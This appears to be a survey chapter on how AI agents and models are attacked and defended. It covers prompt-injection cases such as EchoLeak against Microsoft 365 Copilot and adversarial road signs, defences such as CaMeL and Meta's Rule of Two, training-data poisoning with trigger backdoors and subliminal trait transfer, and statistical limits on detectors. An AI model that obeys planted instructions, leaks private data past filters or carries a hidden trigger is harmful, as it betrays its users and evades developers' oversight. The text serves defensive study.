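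*AgentSys* (2026) reports that spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, did not reduce successful attacks on GPT-4o mini. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, workplace chat, banking and travel while attackers plant instructions in what the agents read. Without a defence, 30.66 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 35.22 per cent with spotlighting. Repeating the user's request after the outside text lowered the figure to 14.69 per cent.

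### Hidden and readable instructions

Some attackers hide their instructions from people, for example by writing them in white on a white page. Fortune (2025) describes how an attacker could use invisible text on a web page to tell an agent to share a user's emails or empty a bank account. Software can look for such text by comparing what the page displays with what the agent extracts from it. Some hidden text will be harmless, such as picture descriptions for blind readers, so a developer may prefer to give the agent only the text that a person could see.

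This comparison does not detect instructions in plain sight. People often email requests to collect files or forward details. An employee can ignore such a request or ask about it, but an agent may simply carry it out.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. They named it EchoLeak. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching their mailbox, files and chats and adding relevant passages to the model's input. Outsiders can't question Copilot, but they can get text into that input by emailing the employee.

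Microsoft used a classifier to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the EchoLeak email got past the classifier because its instructions seemed meant for its recipient. It never mentioned Copilot, AI or assistants. It was also long and covered many workplace topics, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve part of it whatever the employee asked about.

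When the employee later asked a work question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material. It then followed the email's instruction to put the most sensitive details in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

Two other safeguards should have prevented this. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but missed those written in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other addresses on request. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot didn't cite it in its answer.

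Anything in Copilot's input was at risk, including the chat history and whatever it had retrieved from emails, documents and Teams conversations. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study based largely on Aim Labs' account, reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before it became public on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the attack on real victims. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Reddy and Gujral say Copilot now strips the unusual links and embedded images from outside material. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations.

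A careful employee might have found the email odd because it came from outside the company but asked for secrets from elsewhere in the recipient's files, a combination Ravia calls the attack's main red flag. But the attack could work without anyone reading the email, so it only had to look ordinary to the classifier.

### The comparison with scams

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks that fraudsters use on people. Its example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It posed as a friendly follow-up about a company restructuring and listed tasks for the recipient. Unlike the EchoLeak email, it mentioned the reader's "assistant tool" and claimed the tool had permission to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system. In testing, the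 attack worked on ChatGPT half the time when the user asked it to research the day's emails about new employees.

OpenAI says that filters that sort incoming text into attacks and normal material usually miss such emails. To catch one, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the information needed to check it. For example, a filter screening the restructuring email cannot verify whether the company approved the outside system.

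The company concludes that developers should limit the damage a deceived agent can do, much as a business limits the refunds a customer service worker can give. In December 2025, it had already said that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Fortune.

The Decoder calls the comparison with scams misleading, and the two problems do differ in some ways. An employee knows that a stranger's letter did not come from their manager, whereas a model receives both people's words in the same input. Attackers can also practise on a copy of the same product until something works, which they can't do with a particular employee. OpenAI's practical advice still holds, because limiting what an agent can do helps however the attacker deceives it.

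### Attacks in practice and on newer models

These reports come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Aim Labs' parent company sold protection against attacks like EchoLeak, although Microsoft confirmed the flaw. OpenAI was describing its own product and defences. Brave disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser and warned that all AI browsers are vulnerable, but it makes a competing browser. All these cases were demonstrations by researchers, not thefts from real users.

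*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026), a more independent academic source, cites earlier research that found injected instructions on public web pages and elsewhere online. People are therefore planting these instructions, though this doesn't show how often agents obey them.

The team also ran 949 attacks on each of five models, using a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. Attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune. The attacks were standard ones, and a large study in which attackers adapted to each model had found attacks that succeeded against every frontier model tested.

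A low attack success rate can also mean that a model is too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. Only 2.1 per cent of attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but the model completed only 27.8 per cent of ordinary tasks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) found a similar pattern in two families of small open models, where the larger models followed injected instructions more often.

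### Signs that redirect robots

An agent with a camera can take instructions from anything it can read. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether printed signs could redirect drones and vehicles controlled by vision-language models. Some signs gave a command, such as telling a car to go ahead. Others made a false claim, such as saying that a roof was safe to land on or that an ordinary car belonged to the police. The false claims resemble the misleading labels that fool image classifiers.

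The team used another language model to suggest short phrases, then searched for the phrase and colours that worked best across many pictures of a scene. They tested the finished signs on pictures that they had not used in the search. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted:

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5 8B, no sign | InternVL2.5 8B, sign |
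|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for an emergency landing | 0% | 71.38% | 21.88% | 52.22% |
| Finding a police car from the air | 0% | 91.00% | 15.00% | 66.50% |
| Deciding what a car should do | 2.08% | 81.92% | 33.08% | 51.25% |

InternVL often gave the wrong answer even when there was no sign in the picture, so the signs caused only part of its errors. Both the words and the colours of a sign affected how often it misled a model. On the pictures used in the search, badly chosen words misled GPT-4o about the roof 6.3 per cent of the time, even in the best colours. Better words in plain colours raised this to 25.5 per cent, and optimising both raised it to 72.75 per cent.

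Burbano and colleagues then printed signs for a small robot car whose path was blocked by another vehicle. GPT-4o generated an instruction to drive on in 4.28 per cent of cases without a sign, 87.76 per cent with a sign on the other vehicle and 92.5 per cent with a sign beside it. InternVL did so in 17.4, 54.29 and 42.14 per cent of cases, respectively. One GPT-4o answer included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but treated the sign as an indication that it was safe to do so.

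In a flight simulator, a drone always chose a safe roof over an unsafe one. When researchers put a sign on the unsafe roof, the drone landed there in 92 per cent of runs. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked on the driving system, so people nearby might not understand the instructions to the car.

The study tested models that are now old, and it does not show how newer ones would respond. Making robots ignore writing would not easily solve the problem, because a car has to obey road signs and workers directing traffic. A household robot could accept commands only from the people who live there, but a car on a public street has no fixed list of people to obey.

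### The Rule of Two

Developers can limit an agent's powers without knowing what an attack will look like. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes material that an attacker could have written.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

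An email assistant that reads all incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies handles untrusted input, has access to private data and can send messages to others. Meta gives several ways to make it safer. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, so that an attacker's email never reaches it. It could work in a test environment with no private data, where a successful attack would achieve little. Or it could read everything but send messages only to trusted people, or only after the user has approved the draft.

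The choice depends on the agent's job. A travel assistant has to search the web and know the user's details, so Meta would require approval for bookings and payments. A research assistant that visits any website could run in a separate browser that isn't logged in to the user's accounts. An agent's powers can also change during a session. For example, it could search the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening private files.

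EchoLeak shows how hard it can be to count these properties correctly. Copilot read outside email and had access to private files. The image in its answer also gave it a way to communicate with an attacker, which a designer might have missed because Copilot could not send email itself and was supposed to remove outside links. The Rule of Two works only if the developer has found every way data can leave.

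### CaMeL: planning before reading

The Rule of Two applies to a whole session, whereas Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) restricts each action separately, which lets an agent use outside material for some purposes but not others. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models. A *planner* receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but never the outside material. A *reader* processes the outside material but cannot use tools.

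Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in their latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The planner writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

```
message = get_latest_email()
address = reader("Find Bob's email address", message)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email, passes it to the reader, stores the address the reader returns, and sends the reminder.

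Suppose an attacker wrote the latest email and included an instruction to forward all the user's invoices. The planner finished the program before the interpreter fetched the email, and the program contains no step that forwards invoices. The reader processes the attacker's instruction, but the interpreter accepts only an email address from the reader, so even a persuasive instruction can't change which actions the program contains. Security researchers call this control-flow integrity.

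The attacker might instead get the reader to return the wrong address. Willison's original design had no defence against this. CaMeL attaches tags, called capabilities, to every piece of data. The tags record where the data came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). In the example, the interpreter marks the email as outside material, and the address inherits that mark because the reader took it from the email.

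Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy that the user or developer has written. If the policy allows reminders only to known contacts, for example, the interpreter blocks a reminder to any other address or asks the user. A different policy could stop the agent from sending a confidential file to anyone who lacks permission to read it, even a known contact.

Someone has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date. Each policy also applies to one action at a time, so CaMeL cannot easily express some rules about the whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or passed on before the agent finishes. Their extension checks the whole program before it runs and has the planner correct any part that would break such a rule.

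### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Three studies from 2026 compared agents with and without CaMeL:

| Study | Models | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSys* | GPT-4o mini | 30.66% → 0% | 63.54% → 29.97% |
| Xu and colleagues | 15 open models, mostly small | 16.66% → 0.14% | 59.4% → 24.9% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 points fewer |

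The figures are not directly comparable, because Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss of usefulness on a different benchmark and ran CaMeL without the data policies that would probably have blocked some useful actions too. The first two studies also compared CaMeL with defences of their own. Even so, all three found that CaMeL stopped almost every attack and made agents considerably less useful.

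Some of the loss comes from weak planners. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, eight of the 15 models failed to produce a working program in more than 15 per cent of cases, and one failed in 68 per cent. CaMeL used more than three times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, partly because of repeated attempts to fix the programs. The average loss was smaller with stronger models, at 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 instead of 21.6.

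Better planning cannot remove the drawback entirely, because some tasks depend on instructions in outside material. If a user asks an agent to do whatever is on a colleague's to-do list, the planner cannot write the steps without reading the list.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a related difficulty, since they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possible screens. The planner's programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection, the protected agent completed 28.4 per cent on the first attempt and 56.9 per cent in at least one of five attempts.

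Xu and colleagues tried to reduce the dependence on a good planner. Before the model in their system, CapLite, reads any outside material, it lists the actions that will change or send something. Ordinary code then allows an action only if the user's request states every detail that determines whom or what the action affects, such as the recipient or the amount. The agent could remind Bob if the user had typed his address, but would ask for confirmation if the address appeared only in an email.

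None of 13,935 attacks succeeded against the CapLite defence, while 20 succeeded against CaMeL. CapLite also used less than a fifth as many tokens as CaMeL, but agents using it completed only 28.1 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4 per cent for agents with no defence.

### Agents that instruct other agents

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and told a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. They planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address as well.

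The planners of the first two agents never received this instruction. But the coordinator put the summary, including the instruction, into its message to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its planner added a step to email the outside address. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in the team's benchmark worked this way.

The solution is to keep instructions and data separate between agents too. In the team's extended version, the coordinator's instruction can't contain anything taken from a tool's output. The summary is sent separately, and the messaging agent can forward it without its planner reading it. This stopped all the attacks in the benchmark and reduced usefulness by a further 3.2 points on average.

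### Asking the user

Meta's rule, CaMeL and CapLite all rely on people to approve some actions. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party information from a conversation, OpenAI's Safe Url system either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks whether to continue.

When an agent asks a user for approval, showing the actual information it would send helps. A user who sees that an employee's home address is about to leave the company has a good reason to refuse. If the agent only asks a general question, such as whether it may open a link, the user has much less information to judge by.

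Frequent approval requests make people less careful. Suppose an agent asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. The user would see a malicious request about once every 500 days. Willison warns that people who get so many harmless requests may start approving everything, and Meta lists blind approval as a way its own rule can fail. Neither Meta nor OpenAI says how often users catch a malicious request, so it is hard to judge how much protection asking for approval adds.

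An agent can ask for confirmation less often if its developer requires it only for actions that are both risky and unexpected. For example, CaMeL's policies can let messages to known contacts go out automatically. But an attacker can exploit each exception, for instance by taking over a known contact's account.

### False statements

None of these defences stops an agent from relying on false information. Suppose an attacker's email falsely says that tomorrow's meeting has moved to Friday, and the user asks the agent when the meeting is. The agent reads the email and answers "Friday". It has taken no unauthorised action and leaked no data, but the user misses the meeting. Meta says that its rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's answers.

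CapLite leaves the same gap. Its code checks a message's recipient but not its text, which a model may write using outside material. CapLite also does not defend against attacks that aim only to put a particular sentence in the agent's final answer, so Xu and colleagues left 20 AgentDojo cases of this kind per model out of their attack figures.

False information can also determine what an agent does. A CaMeL program may contain conditional steps, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. Foerster and colleagues made an advertisement look like a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. They call this *branch steering*, because the attacker chooses among steps the planner has already written. The false sign on the roof is similar, since a program for landing the drone would have to let a model judge which roof was safe.

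Foerster and colleagues tried two checks. One compared the screen with the page's underlying code, and the other asked a second model to examine the same screen. Attackers got past both checks, each of which relied on material the attacker could alter. In the meeting example, by contrast, the agent could consult the organiser's calendar, which an outsider's email cannot change.

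## Training examples that each look harmless

In data poisoning, the attacker supplies training examples that make the model fail later on inputs the attacker may never touch. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer can't edit those emails but can send messages to people whose mail the filter learns from.

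### Correctly labelled poison

Most earlier attacks on neural networks needed some control over the labels, and a person checking the data could notice a wrong label. Shafahi and colleagues left every label correct. To make a classifier mistake a particular photograph of a fish, t, for a dog, they started with a photograph of a dog, b, and searched for an image x that made this sum as small as possible:

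‖h(x) − h(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here h(x) is the list of numbers that the network's second-to-last layer produces for x, and β is a weight. Keeping ‖x − b‖ small makes x look like the original dog, so a person will label it "dog". Keeping ‖h(x) − h(t)‖ small makes the network process x much as it processes the fish. A network that learns to call x a dog will tend to call the fish a dog too, even though nobody has altered the fish photograph.

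The team added one such image to 1,800 training photographs and retrained only the network's last layer. The attack worked in all 1,099 trials, and accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of only 0.2 per cent. The conditions were easy because the last layer had more adjustable weights than there were training pictures, so it could memorise them all. In a test that retrained a whole network, attacks using about 50 poisoned images succeeded up to 60 per cent of the time. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still describes most defences applied during training as largely ineffective against correctly labelled poison.

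Each poisoned picture looks harmless but contains a small computed change. In more recent attacks on language models, each example may be harmless on its own.

### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a trait of its teacher from text unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning.

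*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. The teacher and student are copies of the same model. Researchers give the teacher an instruction such as "You love cats" and ask it to continue lists of numbers. Software discards any answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format. The student, which never receives the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The researchers then ask it 50 questions about its preferences, such as what its favourite animal is. As a control, they train another student on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction.

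In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on the same 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student trained through a rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that restricts how training can change the model, named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time. When training could change every weight, the student did so only 3 per cent of the time.

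The difference is surprising because developers often restrict training to limit its side effects. Adding more sequences also strengthened the transfer, as did penalising large weight changes. Feng and colleagues suspect that these restrictions favour simpler solutions, which happen to express the hidden preference more strongly. They also found that training every weight can transmit a preference, given vastly more data, although another team had concluded that subliminal learning was an artefact of adapters. Their 87 per cent is a high estimate, because they reported each set-up at the training speed that gave the strongest transfer.

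Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, found the effect beyond numbers, in eight further tasks that included lists of minerals, reasoning about everyday questions and summaries of news stories. Transfer was uneven. News summaries passed on a preference for whales almost every time but never one for giraffes. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models that process pictures.

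### Why numbers can carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. If the teacher's weights then change slightly, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever those outputs are about.

An approximation used by Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, shows why. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J(x) be the matrix of how strongly each weight affects each output for input x. The outputs of teacher and student then differ by about J(x)Δ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction

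d = average of J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ

The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is

d · Δ = average of ‖J(x)Δ‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student moves at least partly towards the teacher unless the teacher's change has no effect on these outputs.

Madl points out that the theorem does not establish how far the student will move. It also covers only teachers whose weights have changed, but the teacher with the cat preference had only received an instruction. Blank and colleagues offer an explanation for that case. They found that the instruction shifts the model's activations in a roughly constant direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference.

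This also explains why the student normally has to start from the same model as the teacher. A shift that makes one model favour cats may not have that effect in another, because models represent ideas differently. Feng and colleagues found some transfer of this kind between different models, but it was weak.

### Ordinary answers that work across models

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that doesn't need a shared starting model. They told a teacher model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom, while giving brief answers to everyday requests. They then removed any answer that matched one of about 100 patterns, such as "Parliament", or that GPT-5.1-mini judged to be positive about the subject.

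The remaining answers still influenced models from other developers. Across four subjects, GPT-4.1 named the intended one as its favourite between 33 and 80 per cent of the time, even after the team randomly removed a tenth of the data. Models trained on answers from a neutral teacher almost never named it.

Filtering the data further made little difference. An AI judge given the subject and the exact attack method flagged only 1.4 to 5.8 per cent of the poisoned examples. Paraphrasing every answer with another model helped more, but GPT-4.1 still named the subject 8 to 60 per cent of the time.

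The judge's detection rate was low partly because the judge, GPT-5.1-mini, had already screened the same examples when the team prepared the data. An attacker could also screen the poison with the model that the defender is likely to use, but a different reader may notice more. According to Feng and colleagues, later investigations found that people and AI judges can often identify the hidden preference by reading the data. Some of the answers that the judge did remove sound British without mentioning Britain, which suggests what to look for. One began "Oh, love, how dreadful", and another listed bin liners among the things people forget to buy for a party.

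### Biographical facts that add up to a person

In December 2025 Betley and colleagues described an attack in which the meaning of the examples matters much more. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) used the same data for new measurements. The data contain 90 questions with answers that match the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. Another 3,000 examples are ordinary requests and school mathematics problems. All 90 questions ask for the answer between a start marker and an end marker, which is an unusual format.

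GPT-4.1 trained on this mixture behaved normally until it was asked to answer in that format. It then gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time, and 11 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned (for example, praising Nazis or giving dangerous advice).

You can't identify someone just from knowing that they like Wagner, but many such facts together can identify one person. If each answer fits one person in ten and the answers are independent, ten of them together would fit one person in ten billion, and fewer than ten billion people are alive. The danger comes from the combination, as it does when someone splits a harmful project into harmless requests, but here the model combines the parts during training.

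The number sequences work differently, and a person could read all 25,800 of them without learning anything about cats. Their signal depends on the model that produced them, so they mainly affect copies of that model. The biographical facts should affect any model that knows enough about Hitler to recognise him. They should also be easier to find than the number sequences, but only if someone reads them together.

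Draganov and colleagues' results support this. A judge told about the attack found all the biographical examples and wrongly flagged only 0.07 per cent of the others. A filter that looked for unusually frequent words also found them all, perhaps because they share the same formatting request. A defender who didn't know about the attack would find them harder to detect.

### Common words as triggers

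A trigger can be a common word, which is much less conspicuous than an unusual format. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) poisoned 100 of 10,000 training examples for models that generate pictures. The poisoned examples paired captions containing "proud" with pictures containing a rainbow flag, "freedom" with an anarchist symbol, and "smart" with a pear-shaped logo.

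One of the models, Janus-Pro, then drew the symbol for 86.0, 74.6 and 40.4 per cent of prompts containing the respective word. Without the word, it drew the symbol at most 2 per cent of the time.

The team also tested whether four security scanners would flag prompts containing a trigger. The scanners flagged 0 to 6 per cent of prompts when the trigger was a common word, usually an adjective such as "cool" or "tasty". When the trigger was a Greek letter that looks like an "o", a scanner for gibberish flagged 70 per cent. The test covered prompts that users send after training, so it did not measure how easily a developer could find the poisoned training examples. Low rates are unavoidable for common words, because a scanner that flagged "proud" would block many harmless prompts.

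For the training data, Braun and colleagues report only that CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, rated poisoned and clean pictures almost equally similar to the phrase "anarchy symbol". A person could see the symbol in the poisoned pictures, so the close scores show that CLIP's score is a poor check, not that the pictures are indistinguishable.

In another version of the attack, the model also wrote a promotional message to go with the picture. Training the model on each pair both from text to picture and from picture to text gave it conflicting lessons about the poisoned pictures. When the trigger was "freedom", this training reduced the share of prompts that produced both the symbol and the message from 57.2 to 2.4 per cent. According to Braun and colleagues, the training does not remove triggers that affect only the picture.

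### Where the data come from

Researchers carried out all these attacks as laboratory tests, which do not show whether anyone has poisoned a model in public use. Such an attack could be hard to recognise afterwards, because the poisoned data would look ordinary.

Developers can reduce the risk by using only sources they trust and recording which model wrote which text. Madl recommends this kind of control for traits that tests fail to find. These studies do not measure how well such control works. Their results suggest that using a teacher with a different starting model should prevent most transfer through number sequences, but would not stop Draganov and colleagues' attack.

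A developer could also cap the share of data from any one source. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so lowering the poisoned share should weaken that attack. But the biographical facts made up only about 3 per cent of their dataset, and Braun and colleagues' poisoned pictures only 1 per cent, so the cap would have to be very low to stop either attack.

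### Screening whole datasets

Checking examples one at a time often fails. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of three anomaly detectors and an AI judge on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones. Most versions found none of the poisoned examples. According to *TraceGuard* (2026), such checks fail because poisoning depends on the combined effect of many examples, each of which can resemble clean data.

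Screeners can instead look for what the examples have in common. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists, and compared the result with answers from a clean model. They then looked for the words closest to the difference. When they had a clean version of the teacher, a term related to the hidden subject was among the 20 closest words in almost all cases. The method did worse when they didn't know which model was the teacher. Every example in these datasets was poisoned, so the signal would probably be weaker in a dataset that also contained clean examples.

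Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict what a dataset would do to a model before training on it. They averaged the model's activations over the examples, then added that average to its activations as it answered test questions. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each subject as its favourite:

| Hidden subject | Before training | Predicted | After training |
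|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

A keyword search and an AI judge detected no risk in any of the four datasets. The new method correctly predicted an increase for three of them, although it greatly underestimated the increase for Reagan. It also predicted an increase for New York City, but that preference almost disappeared. The team tried several strengths for the added activations and reported the best result. A developer could not tell which result was best without knowing what training would do.

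### Testing and correcting the trained model

Draganov and colleagues asked their trained models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and then asked GPT-5 whether anything seemed wrong with the answers. GPT-5 flagged a poisoned model in every evaluation, but also flagged a clean one in 30 per cent. The test was much less effective on models that showed the preference only after a trigger.

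Dubiński and colleagues show that a test can easily miss a trigger. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The poisoned recipes were openly harmful, yet the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. When the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Testers therefore need to include questions that resemble the training data.

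Even that may not be enough. Madl trained student models on answers from a teacher model that tended to agree with false statements, but excluded the words that marked agreement or correction from the training signal. The students still learned the tendency at about 63 per cent of the teacher's strength, and four kinds of audit failed to detect it.

Developers can also try to prevent the change during training. Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the biographical data, so that the model could attribute the odd answers to the instruction. Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without the instruction, even when asked to use the special format. They almost always did when the instruction was present, so the defence had largely replaced one trigger with another. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning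 in Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results from liminal training, which reduced the transfer of animal preferences while keeping much of the improvement in mathematics. Paraphrasing the prompts often failed to prevent the transfer.

Egan and colleagues found a way to remove a trait without knowing what it is. They had one teacher produce datasets for several tasks and trained a separate copy of the student on each. Useful skills should change the weights by different amounts in different tasks, whereas the trait should change them in much the same way each time. If m is the average weight change and S is a matrix that measures how the changes vary between tasks, the estimated direction of the trait is

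u = S⁻¹m

Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which the tasks differ most. When the team removed the resulting direction from a student's weight change, the animal preference disappeared and the student performed its task about as well as before. Pushing the weights much too far along the same direction made the student mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, and a developer could use this to identify the hidden trait. The team tested only animal preferences in one model with 7 billion parameters, and did not try the method on traits that appear only after a trigger.

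## Why filters and anomaly detectors miss these inputs

Padded malware, requests split into parts and poisoned training data got past detectors partly because they resembled what the detectors normally let through. If attacks and harmless inputs are similar enough, no detector can catch most of the attacks without also flagging many harmless inputs.

### The most a detector can catch

Let P₀ be the probability distribution of harmless inputs and P₁ the distribution of attacks. However a detector works, there is some set A of inputs on which it raises an alarm. Its catch rate, also called recall, is P₁(A), the probability that an attack falls in A. Its false positive rate is P₀(A). The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference in probability for any set S of inputs:

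TV = max over S of | P₁(S) − P₀(S) |

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Since A is one of the possible sets S, P₁(A) − P₀(A) cannot be larger than TV. Therefore

catch rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

If the distance is 0.1 and the false positive rate is 1 per cent, the detector catches at most 11 per cent of attacks. More training data or computing power cannot raise this limit.

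The total variation distance between attacks and harmless messages limits how far a detector's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate, but many detectors cannot reach that limit. Suppose a tenth of attacks contain a phrase that never appears in harmless messages, and the rest look like harmless messages. The distance is 0.1, and a detector that looks for the phrase reaches the limit by catching 10 per cent of attacks with no false positives. Now suppose the only difference is that attackers write about certain topics 60 per cent of the time, while other people do so 50 per cent of the time. The distance is again 0.1, but attackers are only 1.2 times as likely as other people to write about those topics, so a detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent catches at most 1.2 per cent of attacks.

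*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* gives a related limit for the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless input. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) concerns text written by AI, but the mathematics is the same:

chance of correct ranking ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

At a distance of 0.1, the best possible detector ranks 59.5 per cent of pairs correctly. The formula can also be used to calculate the minimum distance between the distributions from a detector's results. In the tests of divided biology questions, Llama Guard 3 reached 76 per cent after further training, which implies a distance of at least 0.31. Its weaker result before that training was therefore not the best possible on those questions.

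The bound assumes that attacks come from a fixed distribution. Real attackers can learn which attempts get through and send more like them, which moves the attack distribution P₁ closer to P₀, the distribution of ordinary inputs. How close they can get depends on what the attack must contain. A spammer still has to include the advertisement, whereas a fraudster asking an AI for a cover letter can send the same request as an honest applicant.

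### What context and history add

The bound applies to all the information the detector receives. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper on agents that try to detect their own failures, notes that this includes any reference records supplied to the monitor. Extra information can increase the distance but never reduce it, because the detector could ignore what was added.

Suppose that harmless and malicious emails asking for copies of invoices use the same words, so the distance between their texts is 0. If colleagues send 95 per cent of the harmless requests but only 5 per cent of the malicious ones, the sender's identity alone gives a distance of 0.9. Flagging every request from someone who isn't a colleague would catch 95 per cent of the attacks, with a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

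History helps in the same way. If δ is the distance for one message, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the distance for n independent messages from the same source is at least

1 − 2e^(−nδ²/2)

With δ at 0.1, this guarantees a distance of at least 0.26 after 200 messages, 0.84 after 500 and 0.99 after 1,000. Evidence can build up much faster than this guarantee. In the example with the telltale phrase, an attacker who sends 20 messages has an 88 per cent chance of using it at least once. This is why monitors that combine a user's requests can catch projects whose individual requests look harmless.

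But an operator cannot always collect more messages. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the example of a class of students who each hand in one essay. A prompt injection may likewise need only one email. The formula also requires the messages to be independent, and requests from one user often aren't.

### When attacks are rare

Even a detector with a high catch rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 90 per cent of attacks with a false positive rate of 1 per cent:

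- It catches 90 of the 100 attacks.
- It wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless messages, which is 9,999.
- It raises 10,089 alarms in total, of which 0.9 per cent are real.

The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If π is the share of messages that are attacks, r the catch rate and f the false positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009 per cent, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless messages. If the distance between attacks and harmless messages were 0.1, a detector with that rate could catch at most slightly more than 10 per cent of attacks.

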